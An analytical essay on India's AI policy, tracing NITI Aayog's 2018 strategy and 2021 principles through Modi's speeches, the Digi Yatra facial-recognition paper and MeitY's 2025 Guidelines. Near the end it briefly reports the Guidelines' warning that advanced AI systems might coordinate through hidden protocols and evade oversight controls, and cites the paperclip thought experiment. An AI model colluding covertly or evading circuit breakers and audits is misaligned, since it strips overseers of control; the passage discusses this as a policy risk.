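NITI Aayog also bases the principles on "constitutional morality". This is the idea that the values of the Constitution should prevail over popular morality, especially when the majority would deny a minority its basic rights. It takes the idea from *Naz Foundation* and *Navtej Johar*, two cases about the criminal ban on gay sex. (It credits both to the Supreme Court, but the *Naz Foundation* ruling of 2009 came from the Delhi High Court. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2013 and then struck down the ban itself in *Navtej Johar* in 2018.)

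The seventh principle is hard to reconcile with the third. Suppose a housing app recommends a flat to a Dalit family, from the castes once treated as untouchable, in a building where the neighbours object. The third principle requires the app to treat the family like any other. The seventh, read literally, forbids the recommendation if it would disturb relations between communities "in any way". NITI Aayog does not define harmony or rank the principles.

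The 2020 draft suggests a narrower meaning of social harmony. NITI Aayog linked "social disharmony" to propaganda there and gave the example of Myanmar, where online hate speech and fake news about one community led to ethnic violence. Preserving harmony in that case would have meant protecting a minority, which is consistent with constitutional morality. But Part 1 omits the example, and a company that reads only the final wording could use it to justify removing a minority's complaint as easily as the abuse that provoked it. Since NITI Aayog derives all seven principles from the Constitution, constitutional morality probably takes precedence in any conflict, but Part 1 would have been clearer if it had said so.

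### A worked case: fraud in health insurance

PM-JAY, the public health insurance scheme, gives patients free treatment at approved hospitals and pays the hospitals directly. The National Health Authority, which runs it, uses AI to flag claims that look fraudulent. According to NITI Aayog, a flag never stops or delays treatment. The state's anti-fraud unit receives the reasons for the flag and investigates, and the hospital gets its money once the unit has resolved its queries.

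The authority also gave the vendor reasons to limit false alarms. When it compared bids, it reserved 8% of the score for a system's ability to learn from feedback, reduce false positives and handle errors. Part of the vendor's pay depends on the proportion of flagged cases that turn out to be real fraud. By itself, this could reward excessive caution. A system that raised ten flags, all correct, would do better on this measure than one that raised 1,000 with 800 correct, though the second would catch far more fraud. The authority therefore set a minimum for the number and value of frauds that the system must find.

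For patients, this arrangement satisfies the principles of safety and inclusion well, because they still get treated when the software makes a mistake. Giving investigators the reasons for a flag helps with transparency, and human investigation makes it clearer who is accountable. Equality is harder to judge, since NITI Aayog gives no error rates and the system might wrongly flag small rural hospitals more often than large city ones. NITI Aayog does not discuss the privacy of the claims data either. A false alarm delays the hospital's payment. If that happened often, some hospitals might avoid insured patients, and the software would indirectly exclude people.

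### Part 2 and the missing council

Part 2 of the *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021), which NITI Aayog published in August 2021, set out how to put the principles into practice. Its basic rule was that regulation should increase with the potential for harm. Where AI could violate fundamental rights or was very likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practices compulsory. Companies could regulate themselves in low-risk areas. Where the risk was unclear, regulators could use a sandbox, a controlled trial under lighter rules. Existing regulators in finance, health and other sectors would remain in charge for the time being, and new laws could follow as uses of AI matured.

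Satish and Syal also wanted the government to fund research on how AI affects marginalised communities, find ways to release detailed data where it now publishes only summary statistics, and train officials. Companies selling AI to the government would have to follow responsible practices, and the government could require the same for high-risk uses. In other cases, companies could choose from ethics boards, self-assessment and outside audits. Universities would teach ethics alongside AI and extend their research review boards to cover AI, and applicants for government AI funding might have to submit a social impact statement. The purchasing rule is the most practical of these proposals because the government can write it into contracts without passing a law.

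A new Council for Ethics and Technology would coordinate the work. NITI Aayog had first proposed it in a late 2020 draft, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*. The council would update the principles, advise regulators and help them avoid contradicting one another. Its members would include experts in AI, law and the humanities, as well as people from industry and civil society. Satish and Syal added specialists in the environment, national security and cybersecurity. In both versions the council was advisory and could not investigate companies, fine them or ban products.

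The draft was more detailed about individual projects. A public body buying AI could appoint an ethical committee with a data scientist, a lawyer, a social scientist and a representative of the community concerned. The social scientist had to be "sensitive to local cultural and moral values", an odd requirement given that the principles put constitutional morality first. The committee would recommend whether to approve the system and ensure that people had an affordable way to complain and that whistleblowers were protected. The Centre for Internet and Society had found whistleblower protection missing in 2018. The final text replaced these terms with a short paragraph about optional expert panels and dropped the protection for whistleblowers.

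NITI Aayog had called voluntary self-regulation a good starting point, partly because India lagged in private investment in AI. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked instead in *Going beyond hashtags* for robust regulation of the private sector and restrictions on certain uses according to their risk. Part 2 partly meets the first request but does not list restricted uses.

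The council probably never existed. No announcement of its members or budget is easy to find, and the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, still treated it as a proposal in its assessment of Part 2. NITI Aayog was poorly placed to create it because, according to the Foundation, MeitY had become the lead agency for AI in September 2020, almost a year before Part 2 came out.

Satish and Syal gave the council and the regulators the job of identifying high-risk uses. Without the council, nobody drew up the list that would tell companies when the stricter rules applied. The Foundation criticised the lack of a risk scale like the European Union's and of any procedure for systems already in use. It cited the example of face recognition for taking attendance in schools in Delhi and Tamil Nadu.

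### Facial recognition at airports

*Responsible AI for All* (2022), a discussion paper on facial recognition, was NITI Aayog's first full test of the principles. Its case study was Digi Yatra, a civil aviation ministry programme that lets passengers pass through airports by showing their faces instead of documents. NITI Aayog commissioned the study from the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a research group that had contributed to both 2021 papers, so Vidhi was testing a framework it had helped to shape.

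Digi Yatra is a relatively mild use of facial recognition, because it verifies a passenger's identity by comparing a live face with one stored image. Police often need to search for an unknown face among many images, which produces far more errors. If a system wrongly matched two people once in every 10,000 comparisons, a search of a million photographs would return about a hundred wrong people. A test on airport passengers therefore gives only a partial picture of how the principles would work in policing.

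NITI Aayog said that facial recognition in general must require consent, must never become mandatory, and could not be justified by greater efficiency alone. Taken literally, these conditions would rule out most police searches, since suspects rarely consent, but the paper had no legal force. Kumar, in *NITI Aayog calls for policy and legal reforms*, reports that NITI Aayog also proposed liability for harm and an ethical committee. It left open whether the rules should come from codes of practice and self-regulation or from a statute.

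Anushka Jain, working with Anupam Guha of IIT Bombay, sent comments, which she summarised in *Read our response to the Niti Aayog's draft discussion paper*. A study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University also submitted recommendations. NITI Aayog does not seem to have replied publicly to its critics, but it issued new versions of the paper in 2024. Biometric Update's *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues* reports NITI Aayog's recommendation that passengers opt in separately before their data is shared with third parties.

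By then NITI Aayog had distanced itself from the paper, which it had presented in 2022 as the third in its own series on responsible AI. One of the later versions, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), has a disclaimer that NITI Aayog does not vouch for the data or method and that responsibility for the findings "completely rests" with Vidhi. This makes it difficult to treat the paper's strict conditions as government policy.

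### General AI

The 2021 principles cover only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. In 2018, NITI Aayog had distinguished this from general AI, which could do a wide range of tasks in many settings, and from superintelligence, which would surpass human intelligence. It said general AI was "a long way off" according to the "weight of expert opinion", but cited no survey and gave no date. In Part 1, NITI Aayog explicitly excluded the ethics of both general and superintelligent AI. The principles therefore do not address how people would keep control of a system more capable than themselves.

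The line between narrow and general AI was much easier to draw for the systems in Part 1, such as a breast-cancer detector and a tool for weighing newborns by smartphone, than it is for a language model that can write software, answer medical questions and teach a child to read. Satish and Syal tied regulation to how a system is used, but the developer of such a model cannot list all its uses in advance. They did expect the principles to change as the technology advanced, and wanted the council to be the permanent custodian that revised them.

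## How Modi and his government have used the documents

NITI Aayog's papers had no legal force, and the council it wanted as their custodian probably never existed. Their standing therefore depends on whether the prime minister and his ministries use them. Modi often speaks of AI "for all" and has promoted AIRAWAT, but in his main AI speeches he has named neither the 2018 strategy nor the 2021 principles. Government publications do name them, usually as early steps in a longer history of AI policy. When MeitY issued its own AI guidelines in 2025, it took the principles from a report for India's central bank.

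### Modi's speeches from 2018 to 2025

Modi had set out much of the agenda more than three months before NITI Aayog published the strategy in June 2018. On 18 February, he opened the Wadhwani institute in Mumbai. According to the transcript, narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated Wadhwani Institute of Artificial Intelligence*, he asked whether AI could make up for a shortage of teachers, help health workers reach more people and advise farmers on when to sow. Education, health and agriculture became three of the strategy's five priority sectors. He also asked for tools to translate between Indian languages and to help disabled people, but neither area became a priority sector. He did not use the phrase "AI for All", though he said technology should follow his older slogan *Sabka Saath, Sabka Vikas*, roughly "together with all, development for all".

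Similarities between Modi's later speeches and the strategy are therefore weak evidence that he drew on it. He may instead have influenced the strategy, since he chairs NITI Aayog and the Wadhwani institute contributed to the paper. Or both may have started from India's well-known shortage of doctors and teachers.

In October 2020 Modi opened the Responsible AI for Social Empowerment (RAISE) summit. NITI Aayog had presented its draft principles to experts less than three months earlier, but he mentioned neither the draft nor the strategy. Embassy of India, Cairo's *PM's address at the inauguration of 'Responsible AI for Social Empowerment 2020'* (2020) records five principles of his own, which were teamwork, trust, collaboration, responsibility and inclusivity. He added that transparent algorithms were key to trust and that accountability was just as important. NITI Aayog also wanted transparency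 and accountability, but teamwork and collaboration describe how people should work together, so an auditor could not test software against them.

He also suggested that parents, teachers and friends record their observations of every child up to adulthood, so that a system could report on the child's aptitudes. He said this "human resource mapping" would benefit governments and businesses. He did not discuss consent or who would see the records, both issues that a privacy principle like NITI Aayog's would cover.

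Modi came closest to mentioning the strategy in December 2023, when New Delhi hosted the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy. In PMINDIA's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), the transcript on his official website, he said that "the spirit of 'AI for all'" had inspired government policies and programmes. He also announced an upcoming AI mission for agriculture, health care and education, and promised that laboratories, companies and start-ups would soon share AIRAWAT. The slogan and the proposal for that machine were both in NITI Aayog's paper, which he did not mention. The official summary, narendramodi.in's *PM inaugurates annual Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Summit* (2023), makes the slightly stronger claim that "AI for all" had "guided" the policies.

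Modi went further than NITI Aayog on regulation in some ways. He asked whether auditors could label AI tools red, yellow or green according to their capabilities, and called for international rules on testing "high-risk or frontier" tools. Before the summit, he had written on LinkedIn that India was committed to clearing the way for a regulatory framework for safe and trusted AI, Business Standard (2023) reported.

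In Paris in February 2025, Modi said that India would help make AI "for Good, and for All", and traced that wording to an agreement India had brokered as president of the G20. According to PMINDIA, he also said that the foundation of India's national AI mission was digital public infrastructure, the shared systems that Indians use for identity, payments and data. One of his examples was the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, through which people give permission for one organisation to pass their data to another. NITI Aayog had published a paper on that system in August 2020, so one of its documents does relate to the foundation Modi described, but that document is neither the AI strategy nor the AI principles.

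Modi may have named those two papers elsewhere, for instance at NITI Aayog's own meetings. But he explained India's AI policy to the world on these occasions, and a government that regarded the papers as its founding doctrine would have had good reason to mention them.

### The M.A.N.A.V. vision

Modi presented his own framework at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He called it M.A.N.A.V., after the Hindi word for "human", and described each of its five parts in about a sentence, according to the PMINDIA transcript.

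| Part | Modi's explanation | Nearest idea in NITI Aayog's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and Ethical Systems | AI follows ethical guidelines | The 2021 principles as a whole, especially the one on positive human values |
| Accountable Governance | Transparent rules and robust oversight | Transparency, accountability and the proposed ethics council |
| National Sovereignty | Data belongs to those who generate it | No close match; the privacy principle protects individuals |
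| Accessible and Inclusive | AI is a "multiplier" and not a monopoly | #AIforAll, shared computing and the data marketplace |
| Valid and Legitimate | AI is lawful and verifiable | Outside audits and the constitutional basis of the principles |

Four of M.A.N.A.V.'s five parts have a counterpart in the 2021 principles, but they are so general that they would also match most other lists of AI principles. The 2021 principles are much more specific. If a bank's software wrongly refused someone a loan, the 2021 principles would require an affordable way to challenge the decision. M.A.N.A.V. would require the software to be lawful and the rules to be transparent, but it does not mention discrimination, redress or compensation.

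National sovereignty is the new part, and its meaning is unsettled. In the speech, data belonged to "those who generate it", but in the official summary, PMINDIA (2026), it belonged to "its rightful owner". Three days later, Modi wrote of respect for "national rights over data" in a signed article for *The Jerusalem Post*, which his website republished as *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (narendramodi.in, 2026). If a farmer's phone sends crop records to a foreign company, the first version supports the farmer's claim to the data, the second leaves the owner unclear, and the third supports a claim by the Indian state. The state's claim could also conflict with the farmer's privacy.

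Other parts of the speech are closer to the 2018 paper. Modi said that any AI model that succeeded in India could work globally, and he invited companies to develop in India and "deliver to the world". His claim is a bolder version of the paper's argument for an "AI Garage", without NITI Aayog's caveat about local conditions.

PMINDIA's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Modi cited the "paper clip problem", a thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources because its only goal is to make paper clips. NITI Aayog's 2021 principles considered narrow AI and left out the far more capable systems that this thought experiment concerns. Modi said that clear human values must guide AI and that people must always set its direction, but he did not explain how they could do so with a system that powerful.

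### How officials tell the story

The most direct official claim of continuity came a month after the summit. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine whose editor in chief heads the Press Information Bureau, said that India "launched" the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to promote the use of AI. It then covered a 2021 "draft" on responsible AI, the theme of "AI for All", the IndiaAI Mission and Modi's speech in Paris, as if each had led to the next.

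The magazine gets several details wrong or oversimplifies them. NITI Aayog had published a discussion paper without funding targets, which is less than launching a strategy. The draft on responsible AI dates from 2020, and the 2021 text was the final version. The magazine also says the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission "last year", but the approval came in March 2024. It describes the mission's vision as making AI in India and making AI work in India, which is close to a line from Modi's speech in Mumbai, before the strategy existed.

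The same pages repeat other lines of Modi's almost word for word, including one from 2023 on equality and social justice and one from Paris on humanity's shared destiny. Modi did not mention NITI Aayog's papers in either speech, and it was the magazine's editors who combined the papers and his words into a single account.

The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 briefing, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, is less consistent. It calls NITI Aayog the "anchor institution" for developing India's national AI strategy, but its list of "Policy Foundations for Responsible AI" includes only the IndiaAI Mission, the data protection law and the rules for internet platforms. It omits the 2021 principles, which NITI Aayog wrote to provide such a foundation.

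### Where the 2025 Guidelines came from

MeitY's guidelines are a better test of influence than speeches, because the drafters had to choose a set of principles and explain where it came from. A government subcommittee published a first draft in January 2025. It drew largely on the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*. The draft received more than 2,500 comments, and in July MeitY appointed a new committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. MeitY released the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines*, by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), on 5 November.

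The committee chose seven principles, which it called *sutras*, and said it had adapted them from the Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report*, an August 2025 report on AI in finance. The two lists have the same seven titles in the same order. They also share the sentence that explains the third sutra: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." The sutras match NITI Aayog's list much less closely.

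| 2025 sutra | Nearest 2021 principle |
|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | None |
| People First | Positive human values, in part |
| Innovation over Restraint | None |
| Fairness and Equity | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Understandable by Design | Transparency |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Safety and reliability; security |

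The 2021 principles included a separate one on privacy. The 2025 principles do not, and the committee mostly left privacy to the data protection law. NITI Aayog had derived its principles from the Constitution, while Ravindran and colleagues argue mainly that people will not adopt AI they distrust. That gives companies a commercial reason to behave well, but it is weaker protection for a small minority whose distrust would hardly affect sales.

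The committee also softened what it borrowed. The Reserve Bank of India report held any institution that deploys AI fully accountable for the results, however automated the system. MeitY's version assigned accountability according to each party's function, the risk of harm and the precautions required. It also changed the bank's requirement that humans have final authority over AI to final control "as far as possible". Some loosening was to be expected, because a rule for banks can be stricter than one for every business in India.

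Ravindran and colleagues cite neither the 2018 strategy nor the 2021 principles. The only NITI Aayog publication they cite is the 2020 paper on data sharing that lay behind Modi's remarks in Paris. They knew of the earlier principles but chose different ones. Two committee members, Debjani Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty, held fellowships at NITI Aayog. Ghosh, Ravindran and two others had also served on the Reserve Bank's committee, whose report describes both the strategy and the principles in its survey of Indian policy.

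In the preface to the Guidelines, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, credits the "vision of AI for All" to Modi. NITI Aayog had used the slogan in June 2018, and the phrase first appears in Modi's main AI speeches in December 2023. Modi can fairly claim some of the credit as NITI Aayog's chairman, but the preface does not mention that NITI Aayog had published a strategy under that name.

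### Binding law and the rules since

The Guidelines resemble Satish and Syal's Part 2 more closely on regulation. Both leave existing regulators in charge, tie the strictness of the rules to the potential for harm, and favour sandboxes and voluntary measures. The main difference is that Part 2 was more open to compulsory rules for dangerous uses. The 2025 committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being, and told regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary. It accepted that some voluntary measures might become compulsory later and that new risks might require new laws.

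Relying on existing law leaves gaps that the 2021 principles would have covered. The committee lists four statutes for discrimination by recruitment software, which protect disabled people, transgender people, members of certain castes and tribes, and workers' wages. None covers an employer whose software rejects Muslim applicants. NITI Aayog's third principle names religion, though it was not enforceable.

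The Press Information Bureau (2025) said in December that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But the committee did not list those systems. It recommended developing an Indian scheme for classifying risks, the same task that Satish and Syal had left to the council and the regulators in 2021.

It also proposed an AI Governance Group that, unlike NITI Aayog's proposed council, would have power to make policy. The principal scientific adviser would chair it, and ministries and regulators would fill most of the seats. NITI Aayog would have an advisory seat. The suggested membership includes no civil society groups, although the council would have included them. IAS Point's *AI Strategy India*, a page on a site for civil service candidates, reported in April 2026 that the government had set up an inter-ministerial committee on AI governance, which may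 be the same body.

NITI Aayog had dropped the 2018 liability scheme by 2021, but Ravindran and colleagues later proposed something close to it. They want "graded" liability that depends on each party's function, the level of risk and whether the party took due care. They do not mention the earlier scheme, and a lawyer trying to encourage start-ups might have arrived at something similar without it.

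They also list loss of control over AI, which the 2021 principles had excluded, among the main risks, and warn that advanced systems might coordinate through hidden protocols. Their remedies include human approval at critical points, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where a system acts too fast for a person to intervene. These are sensible precautions for software that makes mistakes, but they would be less reliable against a system that was trying to evade them.

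Within months, the government introduced binding rules for AI-generated content and deepfakes. According to the Press Information Bureau's February 2026 briefing, the rules were made under the Information Technology Act and set faster deadlines for removing harmful material. Modi wrote that the law now required clear labels on synthetic content. The bureau presents the rules as part of India's existing internet law and does not connect them with NITI Aayog's papers. Modi's own speeches are a clearer precedent, since he asked in 2023 whether a software watermark could identify AI-generated material.

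### Continuity or hindsight

The case for continuity rests mostly on the government's actions. It built AIRAWAT, repeatedly focused on health, farming and education, and left AI to the existing regulators. Some lawyers also treated the principles as current. In a commentary on the January 2025 draft, the law firm Fox Mandal listed both 2021 papers among the frameworks that provide "foundational principles" for responsible AI in India. On this view, officials no longer needed to cite the papers because they had thoroughly absorbed the ideas in them.

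But a policy can persist even if the document that first proposed it has no authority. If a document is a founding doctrine, officials should consult it when they make decisions, or at least use it to justify them. MeitY had an obvious occasion to do so in 2025 and used the central bank's report instead. Fox Mandal's list does not change this, because the firm was commenting on the January draft. The final Guidelines differed significantly from that draft, according to a news report republished by LexisNexis as *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025).

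The timing also suggests that the magazine's single story of steady progress from 2018 was shaped by hindsight. It appeared in March 2026, just after India had hosted the world's AI leaders and had most reason to present its policy as long-standing. The story has some basis, since the papers exist and some of their proposals were carried out, but it gives them a role that neither Modi's speeches nor MeitY's Guidelines had given them.
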